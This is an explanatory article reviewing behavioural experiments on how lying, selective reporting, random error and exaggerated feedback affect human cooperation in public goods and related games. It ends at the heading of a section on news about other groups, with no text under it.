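# Distorted Information and Cooperation: What Behavioural Experiments Show

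## Cooperation games and how information about them gets distorted

In a social dilemma, each person gains by not cooperating, yet everyone does better if everyone cooperates. Researchers study these dilemmas by having people play simple games for money. In many of these games, players see a report about what others have done or what cooperation is worth, and the report may be wrong.

Suppose a player in a group of four receives 20 units of money every round and puts 15 into a common pot that benefits all four. Her screen then shows an average contribution of 3 units from the other three players, and in the next round she gives only 5. The rules and the return on each unit in the pot have not changed. If the figure was correct, she has protected herself against people who were benefiting from her contributions while giving little. If the others had actually given 14 each, she has cut her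 contribution to a group that was cooperating, which gives the others a real reason to cut theirs.

### Three games and what they pay

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. With one common set of payoffs, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a defector facing a cooperator earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but two defectors earn less than two cooperators. In a sequential version, the second player learns the first player's choice before choosing.

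In the trust game, a sender starts with, say, 10 units and may pass any number of them to a receiver. The experimenter triples whatever she passes, and the receiver decides how much to return. If the sender passes all 10, the receiver holds 30 and can send back 15, which leaves both better off than if the sender had kept all 10. But the receiver doesn't have to return anything, so the sender has good reason to want to know how the receiver treated earlier partners.

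The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group, and the opening example comes from its most common form. Four players have 20 units each and decide how many to contribute. The experimenter multiplies the total by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each unit contributed yields 1.6 units for the group and 0.4 for every member, including the giver. A player's earnings are therefore

20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

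Economists call the 0.4 the marginal per capita return, which is the amount each player gets back from one unit that anyone contributes to the common pot. For four players to face a dilemma, this return must lie between 1/4 and 1 (Innocenti and Rohde, 2025, *Selective exposure reduces voluntary contributions*). Below 1/4 the group loses money on every unit contributed, and above 1 even a selfish player would contribute.

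| Contributions | Pot after multiplication | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | 128 | 32 each |
| 20, 20, 20, 0 | 96 | 24 for each giver, 44 for the player who kept everything |
| 15, 3, 3, 3 | 38.4 | 14.6 for the player who gave 15, 26.6 for the others |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 20 each |

The player who gave 15 while the others gave 3 each would have earned 23.6 by giving nothing, so giving 15 cost her 9 units. Had the others given 14 each, she would have earned 27.8 by giving 15 and 36.8 by giving nothing, again a difference of 9. The others' contributions change how much she earns but not what her own giving costs her. In a single round, a player who cared only about money would therefore contribute nothing, whatever she heard about the others.

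### Conditional cooperation and the response slope

Most people take such reports into account. Conditional cooperation means contributing more when one sees or believes that others contribute more. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured it directly in the game just described. They asked 44 students in Zurich to fill in a table stating how much they would give for each possible average contribution of the other three, from 0 to 20. Each student also chose a single contribution without knowing what the others gave. A die then picked one member of each group to contribute according to their table, while the other three paid their single contributions. Any entry in the table could therefore cost the student money, and because the students played only once, none could gain by building a reputation.

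Half of the students (22) were conditional cooperators, who gave more as the others gave more. Thirteen gave nothing, however much the others gave. Six raised their contributions until the others' average reached about 10 and then lowered them again, and the remaining three fitted none of these patterns. Only four students matched the others exactly. Most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others, and Fischbacher and colleagues suggested that contributions usually decline over repeated rounds because each player tries to give slightly less than the rest.

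The shares are rough because they come from 44 students, but the pattern has held up well. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and again found that conditional cooperators were the most common type. Eichenseer and Moser (2023), in *Conditional cooperation*, report that people who cooperate conditionally in the sequential prisoner's dilemma also match others' contributions in the public goods game more closely than other types do. In a field experiment, Frey and Meier (2004) likewise found that people were more inclined to cooperate when more others did, though some types of people did not react to others' average behaviour.

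The response slope puts a number on this: it is how much a person's contribution rises when the reported average contribution of others rises by one unit. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, computed it by fitting a straight line to each person's contribution table. Someone who matches the others exactly has a slope of 1. Someone who never gives anything has a slope of 0, and so does someone who always gives all 20, since neither responds to what others do. The average line for their participants was

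contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × others' average contribution.

On this line, an average person contributes about 6.9 units if she believes the others gave 14, and about 2.2 if she believes they gave 3. A false report that the others gave 3 when they really gave 14 would therefore reduce the pot by about 4.7 units for each average reader who believed it.

A report about others' contributions affects a person's own contribution in two steps: it changes what she believes the others give, and that belief changes what she gives. Fischbacher and Gächter also had their participants play ten rounds in groups that changed each time, and paid them for guessing the others' contributions accurately. A new guess was roughly 0.57 times the old guess plus 0.42 times what the others had just given. So even accurate feedback moved beliefs less than halfway toward the others' actual contributions in one round,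 and part of its influence lasted into later rounds. A contribution table measures what people would do if they knew the average for certain. A slope relating contributions to the reported average, estimated from round-to-round play, also reflects how much people trust the report, so distrust alone can flatten it.

It is less settled why people respond to others' contributions at all. The usual explanation is reciprocity, the sense that people owe something to those who have benefited them. The alternative is conformism, which is plain imitation. To separate the two, Bardsley and Sausgruber showed some players the contributions of a second group whose choices did not affect those players' earnings (*Social Interaction Effects in the Laboratory and Society*). The second group's contributions still influenced the players, although reciprocity gives no reason to respond to such people. A distorted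 report may therefore affect cooperation even when it concerns strangers who can neither help nor harm the reader.

### Kinds of distortion

Information is distorted when it is inaccurate, whether systematically or at random, or when it shows only an unrepresentative part of the facts. In cooperation experiments, distorted information can be about how others generally behave, a particular partner's reputation, or the value of contributing.

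*Misrepresentation of group contributions undermines conditional cooperation* (van den Berg, Liu and colleagues, 2022) covers distorted information about both behaviour and reputation. In its ten-round public goods games, played by 870 people in China and the United States, some players could enter a stated contribution alongside their actual one. In some groups, the others saw only the total of the stated contributions, which could mislead them about the group's behaviour. In other groups, they saw each member's stated contribution separately, so a player could also build a false reputation. False gossip about a receiver in the trust game also distorts reputation.

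Whenever players do not know the return on the common pot, information about the value of contributing can be distorted. *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemma* describes a game in which three players each get a private hint about the return and then send one another messages. If the others believe the messages, a player always benefits from sending "high", because the message is free and encourages them to contribute.

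These cases all involve, or may involve, false statements. In *The royal lie* (2013), by Hoffmann, Lauer and Rockenbach, a central authority exaggerated the feedback on contributions. But a report can mislead without containing anything false. In *Managing expectations* (2021), Engel, Kube and Kurschilgen gave players either favourable or unfavourable information about how earlier, unrelated groups had behaved. In *Designing feedback in voluntary contribution games*, players saw only the highest or only the lowest contribution in their group. Every figure was true, but a player who took it as typical would have misjudged the group.

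Random error, unlike selective reporting, doesn't push reports in a particular direction. Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni (2017), in *Self-governance in noisy social dilemmas*, studied groups whose members observe one another imperfectly and can pay to punish one another, so a contributor may be punished for something she did not do. Someone who collects many reports can average out random errors, but if the reports are selected, collecting more of them only makes her more confident in the wrong figure.

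A biased source can still be informative. Innocenti and Rohde let participants choose between two biased sources of information about the return on the pot. The source biased towards "low" reported a low return more often, but sometimes revealed with certainty that the return was high; the other source had the opposite bias. Suppose, for illustration, that high and low returns are equally likely, and that the low-biased source reveals a high return in half of the cases where there is one and otherwise reports "low". The return is then certain to be high after a report of "high", but still has a one-in-three chance of being high after a report of "low". A participant who knows the bias can allow for this chance instead of taking "low" at face value and contributing too little.

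Finally, people may see only part of the population. An influence network is the pattern of whose choices or intentions each person can see. Someone who sees mostly members of her own party may misjudge the whole population, even if everyone she observes is acting openly.

A stubborn source, or zealot, is a player or sender whose behaviour or message never changes in response to others. Such a source need not distort information. If one player contributes nothing in every round and two others give 12 each, a fourth player who is shown their average sees 8, which is correct. A liar, by contrast, may be highly responsive and adjust each false statement to what the group did last. A stubborn player does distort information when that player is more visible than the others. If one member in twenty never contributes, and everyone sees that member and only two or three others, the group looks far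 less cooperative than it is. Stubborn players also exist outside the experiments that plant them, and most give little or nothing. Thöni and Volk found that free riding was frequent and that unconditional giving above the minimum was very rare.

### What the experiments compare

Whether distorted information reduces cooperation depends on what it is compared with. Suppose players give 9 units on average when they hear nothing about the others, 6 when they get accurate reports, and 8 when they get flattering false ones. The false reports then raise cooperation compared with accurate reports but lower it compared with no reports.

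Comparing distorted with accurate information measures what a group would gain or lose if someone corrected the reports. Van den Berg and colleagues made this comparison by allowing misrepresentation in some groups and not in others. Their players knew which rule applied, so the treatment changed both the figures on the screen and how much players trusted them. An overall difference in contributions cannot show how much each change mattered, which is one reason to measure response slopes as well.

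Comparing distorted information with none tests whether people would do better without the source. Innocenti and Rohde compared a group that could consult a biased source with one that had to rely on the odds it had been given. This comparison can inform a decision to provide or remove a source, but it cannot isolate the harm done by the bias, because accurate information also has effects. Liu, Sonntag and Zizzo (2020) list earlier experiments in which information about peers raised contributions, lowered them or made no difference. Uninformed players also do not necessarily contribute an amount midway between those who hear good news and those who hear bad news. In Bardsley's *Control Without Deception* (2001), players who knew nothing about the others gave at least as much as players responding to high contributions.

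A third comparison keeps the distortion the same and varies whether people know about it. In *Designing feedback in voluntary contribution games*, examples of high contributions raised cooperation and examples of low contributions reduced it, as long as players did not know how the experimenters had selected the examples. Once players knew, the two kinds of example no longer led to different results. This suggests that the examples worked by misleading people about the group, and not merely by setting a model to follow. Players may suspect nothing, know that some reports are false but not which ones, or know the exact rule and be able to correct for it. Two experiments on "distorted feedback" can therefore get different results without contradicting each other, if their players knew different amounts about the distortion.

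### Distortion without deception

To study how people react to false reports, an experimenter could lie to participants. Psychologists sometimes do this, but experimental economists have a strong norm against it because lying creates a social dilemma among researchers. *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* describes participants' trust in their instructions as a public good that all researchers share. One laboratory can gain a convenient design by lying, but every later experimenter may then face participants who doubt what they read. Lying can also spoil the current experiment, since a player who suspects that her co-players do not exist is no longer playing the game the researcher wants to study. Economists generally object less to withholding information than to stating something false, though they disagree about what is acceptable.

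The simplest way around the rule against deceiving participants is to let the participants do the lying. Van den Berg and colleagues truthfully told players that the figures they saw were only what the others had stated. Players who knew their own earnings and the multiplier could have worked out the true total and detected the lies, so the experimenters varied the multiplier between 1.5 and 2.5 from round to round and told players only the range. Other experimenters show only selected true figures, announce in advance that feedback may be inaccurate, or use a random device whose error rates the players know. Innocenti and Rohde even told participants the correct probability of a high return after each report, which leaves little room for calculation errors but makes the source far more transparent than most sources outside a laboratory.

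Bardsley devised a method that gives the experimenter full control over what players see. In the version that Bardsley and Sausgruber used, each person faced 13 situations showing what others had contributed. Twelve were fictional, and only the real one determined earnings. The participants knew this but could not tell which one was real, so they had an incentive to treat each one as real. The method recreates the conditions of an earlier experiment by Joachim Weimann, who had deceived his participants about the others' contributions, and it led to similar results. It works well for measuring how people respond to others who give a lot or a little, but less well for studying what happens when people discover that someone has misled them, since the design involves no deception.

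## The case that distorted information reduces cooperation

Conditional cooperators need some evidence of what others have done. If anyone can fake that evidence, people have reason to stop relying on it, and cooperation may fall even when everyone in the group is telling the truth.

Conditional cooperation creates an incentive to lie. In the four-player game with a return of 0.4, suppose the other three players follow the average line that Fischbacher and Gächter estimated, which has a slope of 0.425. A player who gives 20 units instead of nothing raises the average that each of the others sees by 6.7 units. Each of them then gives about 2.8 units more in the next round, and her share of the extra 8.5 units is worth 3.4 to her. Giving the 20 units costs her 12. But if she can give nothing and report 20, she gets the 3.4 without that cost. The other players can work this out, and once they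 discount high reports, a player who really gives 20 but cannot prove it gets less in return.

Punishment also depends on accurate information. Groups often sustain cooperation by letting members pay to reduce the earnings of those who give little, but this works only if members can tell who gave little.

Experiments confirm that many people lie when they can and that their readers respond less to what they are told. The evidence that this lowers contributions is more mixed, and is strongest in groups that rely on punishment.

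### Lying about contributions

Van den Berg and colleagues tested the argument with 465 people in the United States and 405 in China, recruited through online labour platforms. They played in groups of five that they knew would stay the same. Each player received five points per round, and each point put in the pot returned 0.3 to 0.5 points to every member, depending on the hidden multiplier. In the four treatments, players saw either true or stated contributions, shown either individually or only as a group total. The researchers expected lying to do more harm in China, where they thought a reputation for self-sacrifice would matter more.

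Players often lied about their contributions. Chinese players misstated 57.3 percent of theirs and American players 51.0 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. On average, misstated claims exceeded actual contributions by about a third of the player's endowment. Across both countries, 77 percent of players misstated a contribution at least once, 60 percent did so in at least half of the rounds, and 19 percent did so every time. More than a tenth, however, understated their contributions more often than they overstated them. The most extreme lie, giving nothing and claiming to have given everything, made up 10.9 percent of American cases and 4.3 percent of Chinese ones.

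Players also responded much less to what they saw. The response slope from one round to the next was 0.60 with accurate reports and 0.27 when the others could misstate their contributions. The drop was significant in each country separately.

Distrust alone could flatten the slope, but players also had evidence besides the statements. After each round, the screen showed the pot after multiplication and the player's own earnings. If all five members claimed to have given their full five points and the pot was 25, somebody had lied, because the multiplier was always between 1.5 and 2.5 and the true total was therefore between 10 and 16.7 points. With a pot of 40, the claims could have been true. In most rounds players had at most 20 seconds to view this screen, so few may have done the division, but anyone could notice a small pot. A player who relied on the pot instead of the statements would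 show a low slope on the statements while still reciprocating what the others really gave. Some of the fall from 0.60 to 0.27 may therefore reflect a switch to better evidence rather than a loss of reciprocity.

### Why a weaker response need not lower contributions

Average contributions fell in only one of the four possible comparisons. In the United States, no two treatments differed significantly. In China, the possibility of lying reduced contributions when players could see each member's individual figure, but made no difference when they saw only the group total.

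The slope can fall without the average contribution falling, because the slope measures how much contributions change with the report, not their overall level. The following example uses the two measured slopes, but the other numbers are invented. Contributions are percentages of each player's endowment, and claims exceed the truth by 20 points when lying is possible.

| | Accurate reports | Lying possible |
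|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 20 + 0.60 × report | 31 + 0.27 × report |
| Average report | 50 | 70 |
| Average contribution | 50 | about 50 |
| Contribution after a report of 100 | 80 | 58 |
| Contribution after a report of 10 | 26 | about 34 |

In the right-hand column, high reports raise players' contributions less, but players see more of them and cut their contributions less after low ones. These effects cancel out, so anyone who puts the slopes into a model of group behaviour also needs to know the level of the line.

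The Chinese result fits the argument better. Van den Berg and colleagues suggest that Chinese players were more eager to build a cooperative reputation, which helps a group if the reputation is accurate. When lying was possible, the same players may have suspected others of lying to improve their reputations. The researchers recommend public records of actual contributions. Where such records are impossible, they suggest that preventing people from advertising their individual contributions may help, but only in some cultures.

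The cultural explanation is tentative. Each treatment had only 20 to 25 groups per country, and the statistical test for the combined effect of lying, reputation and country was only just significant (p = 0.041). The two samples also differed in more than culture, since 60 percent of the American participants were men, compared with 36 percent of the Chinese. The researchers excluded 63 groups, about a quarter of the total, because at least one member had missed too many decisions.

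Van den Berg and colleagues also report that players contributed less after rounds in which the other members had overstated more, although nobody could see the overstatement directly. The link was significant in the United States and in the pooled data, but not in China alone. The researchers think it may reflect mistrust of high claims.

This link is only a correlation, because the players chose how much to lie. The analysis compared players who had seen similar claims. If two groups both claim four points per member, the group that overstated by more gave less. Its members saw a smaller pot and earned less, and they may have cut their contributions for that reason, much as they would have after an accurate report of low giving. This is a simpler explanation than mistrust. Players in a group whose cooperation is already collapsing may also lie more in one round and contribute less in the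 next, without the lies causing the decline. Players did not seem to misstate their contributions more after others had misstated theirs more.

### The lie, the suspicion and the liar

Most of van den Berg's players lied at least once, so a few unusually dishonest people cannot explain the results. But the experiment could not separate the effect of the lies from the effect of suspicion. An experiment on misrepresented gender comes closer to separating them, because it gave only some people the chance to lie and assigned false identities to others.

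Drouvelis, Gerson and colleagues (2023), in *Large losses from little lies*, recruited 966 people, including students in Britain and Singapore and online participants. They played a game taken from the television show *Golden Balls*. Two players chatted anonymously for two minutes, then each chose to split or steal a £20 pot. If both split, they got £10 each. If only one stole, the thief took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything.

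In the split-or-steal game, unlike in a strict prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner steals gets nothing whether she splits or steals. A player who suspects her partner therefore has no financial reason to steal in response, though she may want to stop the partner from taking all the money.

In the first treatment, players knew nothing about each other's gender, and in the second they saw each other's true gender. In the third, one member of each pair could choose to appear as the other gender, and the partner knew that this was possible. In the fourth, the experimenters assigned one member's displayed gender at random, and the partner knew that it might be false.

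Drouvelis and colleagues' main estimate is that the opportunity to misrepresent raised stealing by 10.6 percentage points compared with no information about gender, and by 11.6 points compared with true information. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first figure runs from 0.1 to 21 points, so the effect could be tiny. The raw differences between the treatments were not significant, and the estimates reached this size only after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, including how long they took to decide, their personality and how far they trusted people in general. But participants answered the questions about trust and personality after the game. Someone whose partner has just taken all the money may be less inclined to say that most people can be trusted, so the adjustment may have distorted the comparison.

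Drouvelis, Gerson and colleagues (2020), in *Large Losses from Little Lies*, an earlier version of the paper, gave the raw rates for each subgroup.

| Players | Number | Share who stole |
|---|---|---|
| No information about gender | 144 | 31.9% |
| True gender shown | 224 | 29.9% |
| Chose to misrepresent their gender | 45 | 64.4% |
| Could misrepresent but declined | 121 | 27.3% |
| Partner could misrepresent | 166 | 32.5% |
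| Appeared under a false gender by chance | 63 | 30.2% |

The 64.4 percent theft rate doesn't show that pretending to be someone else makes people steal, because these 45 people chose to lie and may already have planned to steal. A fairer comparison includes everyone who had the opportunity to lie, whether or not they did. Of those 166 people, 62 stole, or 37.3 percent. At the rate among players who knew nothing about gender, about 53 would have stolen. The opportunity to lie was therefore associated with about nine additional thefts, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Those who declined to lie stole slightly less often than the uninformed players, as one would expect if the people most inclined to steal had chosen to lie.

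Players who appeared under a false gender by chance stole about as often as players with no information, so a false identity alone did not make people uncooperative. The 2020 version similarly attributes the harm to the combination of the opportunity and the intention to misrepresent.

There is little sign that suspicion increased stealing. People who knew that their partner might be lying stole at nearly the same rate as those who knew nothing about their partner's gender. The adjusted estimate is larger, at 9.6 points, but its confidence interval runs from −2.5 to 21.7. Suspicion might matter more in a game where defecting protects a player from loss. This experiment mostly shows that people who lie to a partner are also more likely to cheat that partner.

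### Punishing people on doubtful evidence

Bad information can do more harm in groups that punish free riders. Ter Meer (2015), in *Understanding and Increasing Ethical Behaviour Through Mechanism Design*, reports an experiment that she ran with Bernd Irlenbusch on 276 students in Cologne. They played the standard four-player game for 15 rounds, with 20 points and a return of 0.4. In most treatments, each player made a contribution and then announced an amount, which could be any number. Players did not learn the group's actual contributions or their own earnings until the end, so they could not use either to check the announcements.

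The treatments differed in what players saw and whether they could punish. Each point spent on punishment took three points from the target. In the mixed treatments, each figure on the screen was equally likely to be a player's true contribution or the announced one.

| Figures shown | Punishment | Average contribution | Average overstatement | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True contributions | Yes | 17.5 | none possible | €11.42 |
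| Mixed | Yes | 10.7 | 4.0 | €9.03 |
| Announcements only | Yes | 6.8 | 10.4 | €9.71 |
| Mixed | No | 5.0 | 5.8 | €9.91 |
| Announcements only | No | 5.2 | 10.5 | €9.94 |

In groups with punishment, contributions rose towards the maximum when information was accurate, but fell over time to roughly the level of groups without punishment when only announcements were available. This loss is far larger than any in the experiments on lying without punishment.

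Honest contributors struggled to convince others. Ter Meer also asked players what they thought each of the others had given. When someone gave all 20 points and said so, the others believed on average that she had given about 12 in the mixed treatment with punishment, and only seven or eight when they saw nothing but announcements. The argument predicts this suspicion, which was justified because fewer than a third of announcements were true.

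Doubt about the information then led players to punish the wrong people. In the mixed treatment, players punished high contributors more than they did under accurate information. The difference disappeared when Ter Meer sorted the punishments by what the punisher believed, so the punishers had mistaken these high contributors for low ones. High contributors who were punished gave less afterwards. Low contributors gave more after punishment, but the effect was weaker than with accurate information. When players saw only announcements, low contributors received much less punishment, and it no longer improved their behaviour. Ter Meer points out that a punished player can then raise her announcement instead of her contribution. Players did not add any punishment for suspected lying.

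Groups in the mixed treatment with punishment contributed twice as much as the groups without punishment but earned the least of all. Members paid to punish one another, often the wrong people, and the extra contributions did not cover the cost.

No group had accurate information without punishment, so the experiment cannot show how much lying by itself reduces contributions. The two treatments without punishment provide some indirect evidence. Players relied more on the figures when half of them were certain to be true, yet they contributed no more than players who saw only announcements. As in van den Berg's experiment, contributions did not rise and fall with trust in the reports.

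Not everyone became suspicious. In *Fooling the Nice Guys*, Irlenbusch and Ter Meer (2013) measured participants' generosity after the game through 32 choices about dividing points between themselves and a stranger. In the treatment with punishment and no accurate figures, the 14 most generous participants had marked down the others' announcements by only 4.3 points on average, while the 27 least generous had marked them down by 10.4, almost exactly the average overstatement. The generous players contributed 11.6 points, compared with 4.6 for the least generous, and earned less (€8.95 against €10.14). With accurate information, the two types did not differ significantly in contributions or earnings.

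In this case, the lies did harm because players believed them. Generous players kept contributing to groups that gave little, and they rarely punished because they rarely thought that anyone had contributed little. If they had been more suspicious, they would have lost less money, but they might well have contributed less too. The comparison rests on few people, and the experimenters could not assign generosity, but it suggests that lying can transfer money from cooperators to free riders without making the cooperators stop cooperating.

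### Errors without liars

Markussen, Putterman and Wang (2017), in *Governing Collective Action in the Face of Observational Error*, studied false information that came from random error instead of lying. In their main experiment, 235 students in Hangzhou played in groups of five, and each student either kept 20 points or gave all of them to the group, with a return of 0.4. In some treatments, each report of a player's choice had a 10 percent chance of being wrong. After every round, players learned the true total and how many reports had been wrong, but they could not tell which players had been misreported.

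Each group played four rounds without sanctions, four with peer punishment and four with central fines. Under peer punishment, a player could spend one point to take four from someone else. Under central fines, everyone paid a fee of three points per round, and the computer took 16 points from anyone reported as giving nothing. The groups then voted four times on which system to use for the next four rounds.

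| Where reports could be wrong | Contributions under peer punishment | Contributions under central fines | Groups choosing central fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither system | 14.3 | 18.9 | about 50% |
| Peer punishment only | 9.5 | 19.3 | over 90% |
| Central fines only | 14.3 | 16.8 | about 30% |
| Both systems | 12.4 | 16.6 | about 70% |

The contributions in this table come from the rounds before voting, when groups could not choose their system. Errors significantly reduced contributions under both systems. A small rate of error is therefore enough to damage cooperation that depends on sanctions, even when nobody is dishonest.

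A free rider gains 12 points by keeping the 20. Over the whole experiment, peer punishment without errors took 11.2 points more from free riders than from contributors, almost enough to cancel the gain. With errors, the gap shrank to 6.8 points, making free riding clearly profitable. The share of contributors who received punishment rose from 12 to 22 percent, while free riders received fewer points of punishment on average. Under the central fine with errors, a free rider could still expect to lose 12.8 points more than a contributor, barely enough to deter free riding. Contributions under central fines still fell at first, perhaps because players found the calculation difficult, but recovered somewhat in later rounds.

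Free riders received less punishment partly because some reports made them look like contributors. But players also punished less severely when a report showed someone giving nothing, which Markussen and colleagues attribute to scruples about punishing an innocent person. This reluctance was clear when groups first used peer punishment but no longer statistically significant in the later rounds, when only the groups that had voted for the system were using it. This is also a form of suspicion, but players doubted the accusation rather than a person's claim to have cooperated.

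Groups' votes depended on how accurate the information was. When only peer punishment was subject to errors, nearly every group chose central fines, and lower earnings explained only about half of that shift. Markussen and colleagues think that people also dislike being punished by a neighbour, or punishing one who may be innocent, and would rather leave the mistakes to an impersonal system. Groups also seemed to favour central fines more when both systems had errors, but the difference from error-free groups was not significant over the four votes.

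## The case that overstated feedback can sustain cooperation

Accurate information can also harm cooperation. Contributions to a common pot usually fall over repeated rounds, partly because players who give a lot cut back when they see that others give less. If the feedback hides this difference, generous players may keep giving, and the group may earn more than it would have with accurate feedback.

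The argument depends on how people react to accurate feedback. If every player matched the average of the other three, accurate feedback would lower high contributions and raise low ones by the same total, leaving the group's average unchanged. Contributions fall if high contributors cut back by more than low contributors increase. They also fall if everyone aims to give slightly less than the others, as Fischbacher and colleagues suggested. Overstating the others' contributions to high contributors could remove the first cause of decline, but not the second.

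The lie in this case comes from whoever provides the feedback, such as a manager or a public authority, not from players who misstate their own contributions to keep more money.

### Exaggerating for everyone or only for the generous

Hoffmann and colleagues tested two ways of exaggerating feedback. Lauer (2011), in *Cooperation in Organizations*, describes an earlier version of their work in detail. At the University of Erfurt, 192 people played the standard four-player game for 20 rounds and then for another 20 with the same group. Before each decision, players stated what they expected the others to give on average. After each round, they saw a figure for what the others had given.

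Under uniform exaggeration, the computer showed every player an average 25 percent above the true one, but never a figure below 5 or above 20. Under individual exaggeration, it told a player who had given more than the others' average that their average equalled her own contribution. Everyone else saw the true average.

The following example shows what each player would see in a group whose members gave 20, 12, 8 and 4 units.

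| Own contribution | True average of the others | Shown under uniform exaggeration | Shown under individual exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| 12 | 10.7 | 13.3 | 12 |
| 8 | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| 4 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 13.3 |

Uniform exaggeration makes it falsely appear to the player who gave 12 that the others gave more. But the player who gave 20 still sees that she gave twice as much as the others. The two low contributors receive large exaggerations, although neither had reason to feel exploited.

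Suppose that players who gave more than the figure on the screen drop all the way to it in the next round, while those who gave less move only a quarter of the way up. With accurate feedback, the group's total falls from 44 units to 34. With uniform exaggeration it falls only to about 39, and with individual exaggeration it rises to about 47. These reaction rates are invented, but the example shows how exaggerating only to generous players can sustain contributions better than exaggerating to everybody.

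To avoid deceiving participants, the experimenters warned everyone in the exaggeration groups that the figures might differ from the true ones. Because this warning could itself change behaviour, they gave another 12 groups the same warning but showed them accurate figures.

Over the first 20 rounds, players with accurate feedback and no warning contributed 6.5 units on average. The warning alone lowered this to 4.9, a drop significant only at the 10 percent level. Players with uniformly exaggerated feedback contributed 6.8, which was not significantly different from 6.5. At best, the exaggeration made up for the doubt the warning created. Even this is uncertain, because the difference between 6.8 and 4.9 was not significant over the full 20 rounds.

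Lauer's estimates show that the warning weakened players' response to feedback. Without it, a one-unit increase in the reported average raised a player's belief by about 0.59 units, and each unit of belief raised her contribution by about 0.70. Her contribution therefore rose immediately by about 0.41 units for each unit of the reported average. In the warned groups with accurate or uniformly exaggerated feedback, the effect of feedback on belief was 0.35 and the effect of belief on contributions was 0.47, so the combined effect was only 0.16. Warned players relied more on their earlier beliefs and first-round contributions.

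Their stated beliefs nevertheless stayed close to the exaggerated figures. Their doubt showed mainly in their contributions, which were clearly lower than what they said they expected from others. There was hardly any such gap with accurate feedback. Perhaps players repeated the number on the screen when asked what they expected, and acted on their doubts only when deciding how much to give.

Lauer found that, under uniform exaggeration, players who had given less than the displayed average raised their contributions by two or three units. Those who had given more than the displayed average cut theirs sharply. Players in between, who had given more than the true average but less than the displayed one, hardly changed theirs.

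This pattern fits the argument but doesn't prove it. The players in between had, by definition, given only a little more than the true average. Many of those who knew they had given more than average were further above it, so their contributions had more room to fall. Individual exaggeration is a better test because it hides the truth from all the generous players, including those who gave far more than the rest.

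Under individual exaggeration, contributions showed no downward trend over the first 20 rounds. Contributions in the last five rounds did not differ significantly from those in the first five, and they were far higher than in the groups that received the warning with accurate figures. The feedback's estimated influence on beliefs was nearly identical in both halves of the block, so players did not come to trust it less over time. On average, individual exaggeration overstated the others' contributions by 22.7 percent, slightly less than the uniform rule did. The difference in results therefore depended on who received the exaggeration rather than on a larger exaggeration.

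The experimenters added the individual rule after seeing how players reacted to the uniform one, and only 12 groups played under it, so the result alone would be modest evidence. But a later experiment in Hamburg used almost the same rule with 49 groups, and contributions were again stable, at about 11 of 20 units.

### Showing only the best example

Other experimenters chose which true figures to show players instead of inflating them. In *Designing feedback in voluntary contribution games*, Irlenbusch, Rilke and Walkowitz divided 280 people into groups of four for ten rounds. After each round, all four members saw one contribution from their group. Depending on the treatment, it was the highest, the lowest or one drawn at random. Some players knew the selection rule, while others saw only that one person had contributed a certain amount. Players also earned extra money for accurately guessing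 the others' average contribution.

| Contribution shown | Did players know the rule? | Average figure shown | Average belief about others | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | No | 18.9 | 15.6 | 13.0 |
| Random | No | 8.6 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| Lowest | No | 0.7 | about 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Highest | Yes | about 14.5 | 10.6 | 8.8 |
| Random | Yes | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| Lowest | Yes | 4.0 | 7.9 | 8.0 |

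Among players who did not know the rule, those shown the highest contribution gave 5 units more than those shown a random one. Showing the highest contribution was also the only treatment in which contributions did not fall significantly between the first five rounds and the last five. In a group of four, somebody usually gives nearly everything at the start, so the highest contribution in the first round averaged about 19. Players took this number as a sign of how the group was behaving, and both their beliefs about what others gave and their own contributions stayed high.

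A distorted report can look fairly accurate afterwards if people have acted on it. Players who saw only the highest contribution expected 15.6 units from the others and overestimated the real average by less than 3, because the same optimism had led the others to give more. Players who saw only the lowest contribution expected almost nothing, and their groups soon gave almost nothing.

Disclosing the rule removed most of the distortion. Players who knew they were seeing the highest contribution expected about 5 units less from the others than players who did not know, and gave 4.3 units less. Those who knew they were seeing the lowest contribution guessed the real average almost exactly and gave 4.5 units more than those who did not know. Disclosure thus helped groups that would otherwise have been too pessimistic, but it removed the advantage that optimistic groups would have had.

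The highest contribution might also raise giving simply by attracting attention. Kistler, Su and Thöni (2022), in *Salience in Public Goods Games*, tested this by drawing attention to either the highest or the lowest contribution. In separate studies, they asked players to recall that contribution, asked them to predict it, or showed them only that contribution. None of these methods had a systematic effect on average giving. Players did give more when the contribution they focused on was higher. But they gave less in response to a given amount when it was the highest in the group than when it was the lowest, and the two tendencies cancelled out.

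Players who don't know the rule may still see through a flattering example if they know that someone has a reason to flatter the group. In a second experiment in *Designing feedback*, a fifth player acted as leader and chose the feedback rule. The leader contributed nothing and earned 0.4 units for every unit the others gave, so she wanted them to give as much as possible. All players knew which rules she could choose from, and she decided whether to disclose her choice.

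Of 47 leaders, 35 chose to show the highest contribution, and 19 of those 35 kept the choice secret. Groups whose leaders kept it secret gave 10.2 units on average, compared with 10.1 in groups whose leaders disclosed it, and contributions declined over time in both. Players apparently guessed that leaders would show them the highest contribution. Leaders chose the rules themselves, so the groups could have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that showing people the highest contribution sustains cooperation only if they suspect neither the rule nor the motive behind it.

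Organisations outside the laboratory use selected examples too. *Designing feedback* recounts a field experiment in which Croson and Shang told regular donors to a radio station what one other donor had given. Donors gave more if that gift was larger than their own previous one and less if it was smaller, but the negative effect was much stronger. Costa and Kahn compared households' electricity use with an average based on their most economical neighbours, and the households cut their consumption. But saving electricity also lowers a household's own bill, so this result is weaker evidence about sacrifices for a group.

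### News about other groups

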